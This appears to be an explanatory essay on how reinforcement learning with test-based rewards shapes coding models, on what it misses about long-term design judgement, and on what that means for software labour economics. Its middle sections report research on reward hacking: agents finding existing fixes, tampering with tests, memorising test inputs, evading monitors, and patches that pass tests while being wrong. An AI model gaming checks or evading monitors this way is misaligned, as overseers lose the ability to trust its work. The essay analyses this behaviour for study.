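# Training on checkable rewards, long-term judgement and the economics of AI-assisted software work

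## Background: checkable rewards, software work and the question

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models by using a computer program to check each answer and scoring the model on the result. It suits mathematics, where an answer is often a number, and software, where programmers already write programs that test other programs. AI developers have used it heavily for both since late 2024, and the resulting models are now very good at writing code that works.

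Much software work has no such check. No test run today can show whether a product needed a feature, or whether its code will be hard to change in two years. Many researchers and economists argue that training on checkable rewards therefore automates the checkable part of the job well before the rest, and that this gap later affects what firms ship, whom they hire and measured productivity. Others think the gap is temporary, or that it has little to do with training.

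### How a reward enters training

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks, so developers train it further. Part of this training is imitation, in which developers adjust the model until its output resembles good example responses to prompts. The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

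The choice of scorer matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences so that it can score answers in bulk. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. The reward model's score has to reflect the reply's clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no single correct reply.

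RLVR puts a checking function in the reward model's place. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a program can pull the final number out of the response and compare it with 77. If the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, a program can run the function and see whether it gives 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. Usually the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) covers the general case with a function that can be written

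$$v(p, y) \in \{0, 1, \ldots, K\}$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $K$ is the top score. Only the prompt and the answer go in. How the code fares in its second year of use has no place in the score, unless somebody builds a check that predicts it.

Training then repeatedly samples several answers to each of many questions and nudges the model towards the correct ones. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, recalls that the group first planned to call it reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. The name they chose is broader, since a coding problem can have many correct solutions and a test can accept any of them without a reference answer. Lambert adds that models trained this way still get a large amount of RLHF, so they receive some signal about qualities that no test measures. How much that signal can teach them about software design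 is a separate question.

A verifier is whatever determines whether an answer is acceptable, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a grading model or a person. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for checks that return pass or fail and can block a change.

### The life of one change

Suppose a chain of clinics runs its own booking system, and too many patients miss their appointments. Someone requests a feature that lets patients cancel online up to two hours beforehand. A programmer writes the code, perhaps with a coding assistant that suggests code as they type, or gives the whole task to a coding agent, which edits the files, runs the result and tries again when something breaks. A compiler or type checker reports within seconds whether the code is well formed. Tests, which are small programs, then confirm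 that a patient can cancel three hours ahead but not one hour ahead. A program can do all these checks in minutes, but it cannot check as quickly whether two hours was the right limit, or whether the tests should have covered a patient who books only ninety minutes ahead.

The code and its tests go into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that must be approved before it joins the main code. During review, another engineer or agent reads the proposal and may ask for changes. The automated checks run again, but a good reviewer mostly considers other questions, such as whether the system already has a cancellation rule somewhere and whether this one belongs in the file where the author put it. After approval, the change joins the main code and eventually goes out in a release, a version available to users. Release tools can confirm within minutes that the new version starts and responds,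 but it takes at least weeks to find out whether missed appointments fall.

Maintenance comes next and lasts as long as the software does. The chain opens a clinic in another time zone, and the surgical department wants a limit of 48 hours. If the author wrote "two hours" in eleven places in the code, each of these changes takes a day instead of ten minutes. Engineers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that a change which works today creates later. A clinic that needs the button by Monday may be right to accept that debt.

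Gorinova and colleagues sort the feedback on a change by how long it takes to arrive. Tests, type checks and style checks return results in seconds to minutes, and reviewers' requests arrive in minutes to hours. Acceptance of the pull request, reversals, incident reports and customer complaints take days to weeks. They consider the slowest signals the closest to the truth but also the hardest to trace to any one change. The time-zone problem takes even longer to appear than the signals they list.

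Much of the training uses tasks whose results can be checked quickly. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes how the team turns real pull requests into exercises. They take a fix that a project has accepted, restore the code to how it was before the fix, and reward the model if its own repair passes the accompanying tests. Somebody has already noticed the problem and decided that it was worth solving, and the exercise ends before the repair's later effects can be seen.

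### Judgement and taste

Long-term judgement means choosing well when the quality of the choice becomes clear only later or is hard to score. The clinic faces at least three such choices.

The first is which feature to build. A cancel button and a text-message reminder could each plausibly reduce missed appointments, and competent code for either would pass its tests. To learn which one works, the clinic has to build at least one, wait, and compare the results with those from a period when other things were different too.

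Another choice is where to draw the boundary between modules, the parts of a program that each have their own job. Say the clinic has one module for bookings and another for billing, and it charges a fee for late cancellations. The two-hour rule could go in either. Both versions work today, but if the rule is in billing, every later change to the booking policy means editing code that handles money. The better boundary depends on future changes, which nobody can predict for certain.

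Deletion is another example. An old routine lets patients cancel appointments by telephone keypad, and the logs show no use of it for months. Deleting it would make the system smaller and easier to understand. But one rural clinic may switch it on every winter when the internet connection fails. If nobody wrote a test for the routine, the tests will pass whether or not it is deleted.

Knowing more techniques does not settle such questions. In *Every Trick in the Book*, Calçado (2026) gives the example of database access, where a model has learned every documented way to build that layer of a program but still has to pick one for the application at hand. Calçado has worked with AI coding systems since 2023 and finds that agents, left alone, generally copy the patterns already in the code, which may be the ones the team is trying to get rid of. When they find no pattern, they usually write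 the simplest thing that works, sometimes even though code a few modules away already solves much the same problem.

Taste is the part of judgement that skilled people apply without being able to write it down as a rule. Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, uses "judgement" for deciding which problems are worth solving and "taste" for telling what is good, and thinks agents need help with judgement and truly struggle with taste. Su (2026), in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, replies in effect that for many people the word just means whatever AI currently cannot do, so its meaning shifts each time the models improve. That is a fair criticism of loose uses of the word, but it applies less to the clinic's choices, because each has consequences that somebody could eventually measure, such as missed appointments or hours spent on later changes.

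The judgement gap is how much worse models do on such choices than their results on checkable tasks would suggest. The measure is relative, so a model could design software better than most engineers and still show a gap if it were further ahead of them at passing tests.

### What coding agents can do in December 2026

The usual measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated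 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

METR also set tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Even so, newer models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

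Figures from daily work are lower than the benchmark figures. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI (2026), in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, cautions that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret that difference. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes part of it to selection, because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark and real work is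 messier. Poor judgement is one possible cause of the lower success rate on real work, but vague instructions and missing context would lower it too.

Even so, people use agents in ordinary jobs. Russo, who leads engineers at the video company HeyGen, reports in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (2026) no longer writing code by hand and usually seeing an implementation for the first time in the pull request.

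### The chain of claims

The argument that runs from training to the economy has five steps:

1. The training reward carries little information about qualities that show only later.
2. Models therefore lag on choices that depend on those qualities.
3. The code they write therefore costs more later, or needs more checking before anyone can rely on it.
4. The output of finished software therefore rises by less than the output of code.
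5. Employment and productivity statistics therefore reflect the smaller rise, and the work that remains for people shifts towards judgement and checking.

Each of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right. Skill learned on checkable tasks might carry over to design. Messy code might matter less once agents maintain code as well as write it. A disappointing productivity figure is also very weak evidence of a problem with the rewards, because slow-moving firms would produce the same figure even with perfectly trained models.

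People who accept that there is a lag disagree about whether it will last. The Qwen Team give the best technical reason to expect that it will. They argue that every verifier is a stand-in for what people want, that people often cannot say what they want until they see it go wrong, and that training against a stand-in widens the distance between the two. They conclude that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. If the lag lasts, models' judgement should keep trailing their test results however high those results rise. But the Qwen Team also trained on feedback from users and gained 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark, so their argument is against relying on a fixed verifier and leaves plenty of room for better ones.

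A second view is that checkability only determines the order in which tasks are automated. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, expects checkable tasks to advance fast while creative and strategic ones lag. On this view, the slower tasks can still catch up. The blog post *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* notes that many aspects of code quality are verifiable, which would make them suitable for training. For example, a program can count the clinic's eleven copies of "two hours". There are also early signs that AI is contributing more to research. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Choices like the one between the button and the reminder are harder cases for this view, because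 nobody has yet found a quick substitute for waiting to see how they turn out.

The third view attributes the economic lag to organisations and demand. Even an agent with excellent judgement would add limited value if its firm required a human to approve every change, or if customers wanted only so many new features. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that compulsory human review of AI-written code makes review the next bottleneck, and that agents should take it over, though the paper relies on existing studies and reports no new experiment. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, likewise expects overall research progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. If this view is right, a firm that changes its approval rules will gain more than one that waits for a better model. But the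 causes are hard to separate, since a firm may insist on human review precisely because its engineers have seen the mistakes agents make without it.

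## What a test-based reward teaches and what it leaves out

### One training step

Suppose a developer turns the clinic's cancellation feature into a training task. The model receives the code and the written request, and the training software holds the feature's tests. A common training rule for such tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One step runs as follows:

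1. The model attempts the task several times, say eight. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and records a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training software computes each attempt's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than its group.
4. The software adjusts the model so that whatever it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and whatever it wrote in attempts with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Two further terms in the full formula limit how far the model moves.

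The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. If six of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.433. Each pass then gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, about +0.58, and each failure gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, about −1.73. Failures get the larger number because they are rarer in this group.

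Suppose two of the six passing attempts are clean, with the two-hour limit in one place, and four are tangled, with the limit copied into eleven places. All six get +0.58, so the tangled style gets twice as much total reinforcement because the model produced it twice as often. If tidying the code makes an attempt more likely to break a test, clean attempts will also fail more often, and training will discourage them.

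If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, the update from one task equals $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, multiplied by the contrast between the average passing attempt and the average failing one. For a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when the attempts split four to four, 0.43 at six to two, 0.33 at seven to one and zero when all pass or all fail. They calculate that on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, about 44% of groups of eight would all pass or all fail.

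A popular variant of GRPO skips the division by $\sigma$. Passes in the example would then get +0.25 and failures −0.75, and the clean and tangled patches would still tie. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of tasks the model always solves keeps growing during training, so its trainer discards groups whose answers all pass or all fail and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. This saves computation, but a task drops out once the model passes it reliably, when all that is left to learn from it is the difference in quality between passing answers.

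### Faults the tests miss and costs that come later

A patch can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches that developers had used to train an open coding agent, each kept because it passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 of them beside the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged most of those differences harmless but judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes, including one that removed security checks from a login service. Two other training sets had rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled these cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the great majority of accepted patches seem to fix the reported bug.

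But the audit compares behaviour, so it would pass both a program with one copy of a rule and a program with eleven, since they behave the same way. *The Verification Horizon* describes the same problem with bug fixes, which range from repairing the underlying cause to hiding only the symptom. Both kinds can pass, and the Qwen Team lists telling them apart as an open problem.

Other problems arise after the episode (one complete attempt at a task) has ended. The clinic's tangled patch causes no trouble until the surgical department asks for its 48-hour limit. A developer could in principle wait six months to see how each patch fared before giving out the rewards, but somebody would have to maintain eight versions of the booking system in the meantime. The feedback would also describe attempts by a model that the developer had long since replaced. *DeepSeekMath* has some small-scale evidence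 that this matters. Training a small model on correct answers from its current version worked about as well at first as training it on correct answers from its starting version, and clearly better later. That evidence comes from mathematics problems, and a record of which designs aged well would surely still be useful, but it would be a poor substitute for a reward that arrives the same day.

### Crediting one decision for a late result

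Even a result that arrives within the episode may be hard to trace to its cause. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this difficulty, known as the credit-assignment problem. A coding agent typically takes 20 to more than 100 turns on a software task, where a turn is one response and the output of any command it runs or file it opens. The agent gets through 100,000 to 500,000 or more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. GRPO gives all those tokens the same advantage, so if a wrong call at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, dozens of sensible later calls receive the same penalty.

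Over many attempts, a choice that raises the chance of passing will appear more often among the passes, so it is reinforced on average. Long episodes make learning noisier and more expensive, but the rewards still contain information about which choices help. Zhang warns against assuming that the noise grows with length by some universal rule. Averaging can't help with the clinic's module boundary if the code passes equally often with the cancellation rule in the booking module or the billing module, because the reward then contains no information about which place is better.

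Zhang defines the credit a decision deserves as the difference in expected reward between the action the agent took and some alternative, with everything before that point held fixed. For code, a trainer can sometimes measure this directly. It can save the state of the repository at turn 3, finish the task several times from each choice and compare the pass rates. Zhang shows that this comparison is unbiased if the trainer restores the whole state, including parts the agent cannot see. With only a text log, a trainer may be unable to tell even whether a decision helped or hurt. Nobody can save and restore a clinic with its patients and staff, which is one reason product decisions are much harder to credit than coding decisions.

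Re-running from every turn takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried estimates that need less. AgentPRM, one of the methods in the survey, trains a second model to predict from each turn how well the attempt will go, and its developers report needing about an eighth as much data as with re-running. Another method, HCAPO, uses a language model to review a finished attempt and predict what other choices would have led to. That may well be useful, but the results are predictions rather than observed outcomes. Scoring individual steps also beat scoring only final answers in *DeepSeekMath*, although a step in a mathematical argument is usually easier to check than an agent's decision to open one file before another.

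### Optimising against the test

The problems so far would exist even if the model never tried to exploit the tests, but training harder adds another. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues optimised against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score kept rising, while the true score peaked and then fell. Whether tests have this problem too is disputed. Lambert writes that most set-ups for mathematics and code need no learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation there, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* likewise counts running a program among the few reliable checks. Running a program reliably shows what it does on the inputs tried, but a test suite covers only a sample of possible inputs and usually does not check how the agent arrived at its patch.

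*The Verification Horizon* has the best direct evidence that test rewards can fail in the same way. The team reviewed a Qwen model's attempts at tasks built from real pull requests, after removing later changes from the project histories and cutting off internet access where a task did not need it. The model passed the tests in 59.99% of all attempts. It searched for the existing solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those passed. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the scoring scripts passed less often than average, which suggests that the team's precautions had made tampering ineffective. But searching for the solution still helped, and a reward based only on the final code would reinforce it.

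The team then trained the model with and without a behaviour monitor. The monitor checks everything the agent did, including its commands, network requests and file edits, and the trainer reduces the reward when it finds a suspicious pattern, such as a search for the original pull request. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examines new attempts for tricks the monitor does not yet detect. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

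| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed the tests with no flagged behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with flagged behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The training curves also show that, without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while clean performance dropped sharply.

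This experiment has a weakness because it used the same monitor to shape the training and to identify clean passes, so any trick the monitor missed would count as a clean pass. Rajan cites two other studies in which models evaded monitors during reinforcement learning. Even so, evasion alone would not easily explain a fall from 28.57% to 0.56% alongside a large rise in clean passes.

Other recent measurements are consistent with the Qwen result, though their findings are mixed. Rajan asked models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. So a test suite that is adequate for one model may be weak for its successor, as expected from the Qwen Team's argument. But Rajan told the models to cheat and showed them part of the correct fix. Without that excerpt, Sonnet 5.5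 succeeded on 32.0%.

Models appear to cheat much less when nobody has told them to. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on another benchmark, DeepSWE, and confirmed only 12 as wrong, which is a strict lower bound. TestJack, a separate audit with different models and a different rule for what counts as wrong, rejected 43.5% of the passing runs it examined on the same benchmark, so the real rate is unknown.

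*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents larger jobs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Visible tests checked each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew with the size of the job. In the worst cases, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. Giving agents more rounds of improvement did not reliably close the gap. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply memorised the test inputs.

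Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, the usual term for raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. That seems too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to join two features and fails would also widen the gap. Size also explains only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which is good evidence that more capable models are somewhat better at making the parts of a program fit together. This is compatible with Rajan's finding, since a stronger model can be better at cheating when asked to and still have less need to cheat otherwise.

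One comparison suggests that reinforcement learning itself may cause the cheating. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, took the shortcuts far more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives the rates as 13.9% and 0.6% and calls the comparison suggestive. That description is about right, because the comparison covers only one pair of models, and they also differ in that R1-Zero skipped the ordinary fine-tuning on example responses that V3 had.

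Most of these studies count software that does not work as intended. *EvalSafetyGap* also lists a milder kind of reward hacking, putting too little effort into quality that nobody measures. This kind is the most relevant to long-term judgement, but none of these experiments isolates it.

### Changing the reward

The test fails to distinguish clean code from tangled code, but reinforcement learning can use that distinction because the advantage formula accepts any number as a reward. For the clinic's eight attempts, a program could count copies of the cancellation rule and give a clean pass a reward of 1, a tangled pass 0.5 and a failure 0. With two clean passes, four tangled ones and two failures, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.354. The clean attempts then get an advantage of +1.41, the tangled ones zero and the failures −1.41. The model can still learn when all eight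 attempts pass. If two are clean and six tangled, the clean ones get +1.73 and the tangled ones −0.58.

Longer episodes could capture some of the later problems in the same way. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents keep building on their own code through a series of changes. Each step has its own tests, and most steps also re-test earlier behaviour. Some steps ask for faster code and reward the agent only if the result is both correct and fast enough. An agent that wrote the two-hour limit in eleven places at step one would have to find and update all eleven when step four changed the limit. The step-by-step version of the method in *DeepSeekMath* credits each token with the sum of the normalised rewards from that point on, so the reward at step four could affect the credit given to the code written at step one.

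This reply rules out the strong claim that reinforcement learning can never teach design, but it gives less reason to think that developers can teach it cheaply. Longer episodes cost more to run and make credit assignment harder. Somebody also has to choose the later changes in advance, while the clinic's real future includes a rural branch that nobody thought of. And a model could exploit each new check. For example, it could get round the duplicate counter by writing the limit as 120 minutes in one file and 7,200 seconds in another.

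An imperfect check may still be well worth having. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates picking the best of 4,096 candidates using a check whose scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality. This yields about half the improvement of a perfect check. But the simulation keeps the correlation fixed, and the paper predicts that substitutes such as human raters and AI judges will become less reliable as a model trains against them. A coding episode of any length also can't show whether the clinic's patients would have preferred a text message to a cancel button.

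### What training environments do now

Much of the current effort goes into making sure that correct solutions pass the tests and incorrect ones fail. *The Verification Horizon* describes an AI judge that checks before training whether each task's instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Some tasks depended on private chat discussions, and some tests expected a typo in the output. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. Filtering also changed which tasks appeared hard, because the tasks the model never solved included many more bad ones than the others did.

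Stronger tests are hard to produce. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known cheats, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the correct fix. Running each test on both the correct fix and the wrong one solves most of this problem, and Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. The work is slow for people too. The maintainers of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks from the new version.

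It is unclear how much this effort improves the trained model. Rajan cites one project that reported gains from stronger tests, but also a preregistered trial on short Python exercises in which leaky tests changed the final score by only 0.20 points. Short exercises leave little room for the shortcuts that Qwen's agents found, so the trial is weak evidence about long tasks.

Some training environments go beyond tests. The Qwen Team uses several kinds of learned reward, including a judge that operates web pages in a browser. For its training on user feedback, the team collected 535,737 rounds of conversation between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative and 3.5% were positive. Over half of the complaints concerned errors in execution, and about a fifth concerned misunderstood requests. This feedback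 is an advance on a fixed test because it comes from people who know what they wanted. But they give it during the conversation, usually long before anyone has to maintain the code.

For programs written from scratch, the team uses an AI evaluator that inspects the finished code, runs its own checks and gives an overall score. Training on examples the evaluator approved raised a model's benchmark score to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the same size. To choose the evaluator, the team compared its scores with the results of each project's original unit tests. In the best configuration, the program the evaluator scored highest also did best on the tests 70.4% of the time. This comparison would have penalised an evaluator for correctly preferring a cleaner program that failed one more test.

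## Why checkable tasks are expected to be automated first

### Wei's rule and Karpathy's conditions

Developers can invent new rewards, but it is much easier to train a model on a task that already has a good check. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns this into a forecast. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

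1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Checking at scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

Wei argues that fast checks run in parallel let a neural network make many training updates in a given time, and that accurate checks make each update more informative. Pass-or-fail checks lack the fifth property, a graded score, but Wei points out that averaging over many examples produces one. Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by sophisticated guess-and-check. One problem it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons, has all five properties. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable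 problem of this sort within a few years.

Calling this a "law" overstates it. Wei gives no unit for verifiability, so "proportional" can only mean that more of one goes with more of the other. The main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there is little record of how AI does on tasks that lack them. This makes the benchmark record a weaker reason to believe Wei's rule than the mechanism is. The blog post *Benchmarking Real Work* makes a similar complaint about time horizons. It argues that existing evaluations contain too few "fuzzy" tasks, where the goal is unclear or it is hard to tell whether it has been met, and that long software jobs contain more of them.

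Karpathy reaches much the same conclusion by asking whether a model can practise the task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). The last two conditions roughly cover Wei's list. The first adds a distinction between the clinic's software, which can be reset, and the clinic itself, which can't. Karpathy says that for tasks that fail these conditions, models have to rely on imitation or on skill that happens to generalise from other training.

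In an interview at Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), Karpathy said that a leading model could restructure a codebase of 100,000 lines and yet advise walking to a car wash, as Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. Karpathy also described an agent that tried to match customers' payments to their accounts by email address. This method fails when a customer uses two addresses, but a test with only one address would still pass. He says that a model's strengths also depend on what its developer chose to include in training, which makes the order of automation partly a business decision.

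### Older theories of which tasks machines take over

Economists had a similar rule long before language models. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in the rest. People often cannot state the rules they follow, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed, and this limited automation. Driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a cheque both counted as non-routine in 2003.

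Machines have since learned to do both without anyone writing down the rules. People can easily read a cheque, for example, so developers could train machines on their answers. Karpathy describes the change as a move from automating what people can specify to automating what they can verify.

The older rule implies that taste is safe from automation because nobody can write it down as a program, but the newer one implies that it could be automated wherever people can recognise a good result. An engineer who cannot define clean code but reliably picks the cleaner of two versions provides a training signal. The rules also differ on work that is easy to specify but tedious to check. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. An ordinary program does the sum perfectly without any training, so a task can be automatable without being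 easy to check.

The older theory has much better evidence, though. Autor and colleagues used American job data from 1960 to 1998 and found that people did less routine work from the 1970s on, with the shift concentrated in industries that were computerising quickly. In the 1960s, before most of that computerisation, the shift was small and statistically insignificant. Nobody has yet done a comparable test of verifiability across an economy.

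Acemoglu's version, which first circulated in 2024, is closer to Wei's. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) separates tasks that are easy for AI to learn from tasks that are hard. In the hard ones, the right decision depends on many details of the context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Both Acemoglu and Wei would expect AI to add a number to a form well before it can plan a merger. They differ on tasks like tracing a fault through a large codebase, where success is easy to check but the right steps depend heavily on context. Wei's conditions imply that this task will be automated early, while Acemoglu's definition places it somewhere between easy and hard. Agents now do a lot of this work, which supports Wei's view.

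*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the order of automation as depending mainly on data. Performing a task produces data that make machines better at that task and sometimes at related ones. A task with an excellent check could still be automated late because few people perform it, or because it is too unlike the tasks with plentiful data. The paper also describes a "core" of closely related sectors that automate quickly and keep supplying each other with data, while the rest of the economy automates later. Software seems likely enough to belong to such a core.

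A recent attempt to measure all this is the index that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built from 17,951 task descriptions covering the American economy. Language models gave zero to any task that needs a body, then scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how firmly someone can verify the result, how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting and how often feedback arrives. The index for a task is

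$$RL = \frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

where $\bar{S}$ is its average score. Computer and mathematical occupations come out highest as a group, at 56.1. Among single occupations, data entry keyers lead with 76.1. By seniority, mid-level workers are the most exposed and executives the least. The index also gives high scores to power plant operators and railroad conductors, whom earlier measures of exposure to language models had rated low because their work involves little text.

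The ranking is useful, but averaging the scores is a problem. A task with perfect scores on seven dimensions and the lowest score on verification would get 87.5, even though a developer would have no good way to reward a model for doing it. If Wei is right, a missing check should hold back automation of the whole task.

Other theories order the same jobs differently. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities people find effortless, such as grasping objects, are often harder to automate than abstract reasoning. It ranks management among the most exposed kinds of work, while the reinforcement-learning index puts executives at the opposite end. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) covers a new book whose three authors expect the messiest jobs to survive, rather than the hardest, which is closer to the verifiability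 view. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet tested their reinforcement-learning index against where firms automate, so it cannot settle the disagreement about managers.

None of this is a forecast for whole jobs. An earlier study by Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks within each occupation and put the share at 9–14% across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. A programmer's job likewise contains tasks from both ends of Wei's scale.

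### Six tasks in a software team

Some of the clinic's software work is much easier to check than the rest. The table applies Wei's and Karpathy's conditions to six of the team's tasks, listed roughly in the order the conditions imply they will be automated.

| Task | What counts as success | Time to check one attempt | Main obstacle to a good reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a failing test | The test passes and the others still pass | Seconds to minutes | Tests can accept a wrong fix |
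| Speed up a slow search | Same results in less time | Minutes | Timings vary between runs |
| Build online cancellation from a written request | The feature does what the requester meant | Minutes, once somebody has written tests | The request may be ambiguous |
| Merge eleven copies of a rule into one | Same behaviour, easier to change | Minutes for behaviour, months for ease of change | A count of copies is only a stand-in |
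| Choose between a cancel button and a text reminder | Fewer missed appointments | Weeks or months | One chain of clinics, with many other things changing |
| Choose an architecture, the program's overall division into parts | Less work on later changes | Years | Nobody knows what the later changes will be |

The search task is the only one near the top with a naturally continuous reward, since each millisecond saved increases it. Online cancellation comes later because someone must first decide what the clinic wants and turn the request into tests. If only the coding is automated, someone still has to make that decision.

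The order of the last two rows depends on whether one uses Wei's conditions or Karpathy's. Wei's favour the choice of feature, because the number of missed appointments is undisputed and available within months. Karpathy's favour the architecture, because a trainer can copy the repository, try ten invented changes on each design and measure the work involved in an afternoon, but can't rerun the clinic's spring with a reminder in place of the button. The invented changes may be a poor guide to the real ones, but it could still be easier to train a model on architecture than on product choice, even though architecture's real consequences take longer to appear.

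How easily software can be checked depends on what the check covers. In Wei's example, a team of engineers may need years to write a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. The layperson can see whether a page loads or a photograph posts, but not whether next year's changes will take a day or a month. In the interview that Dubach summarises, Karpathy gives an impression of AI-written code that fits this distinction: the code works but is bloated, full of copying and built on brittle abstractions.

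### Several ways of being hard to check

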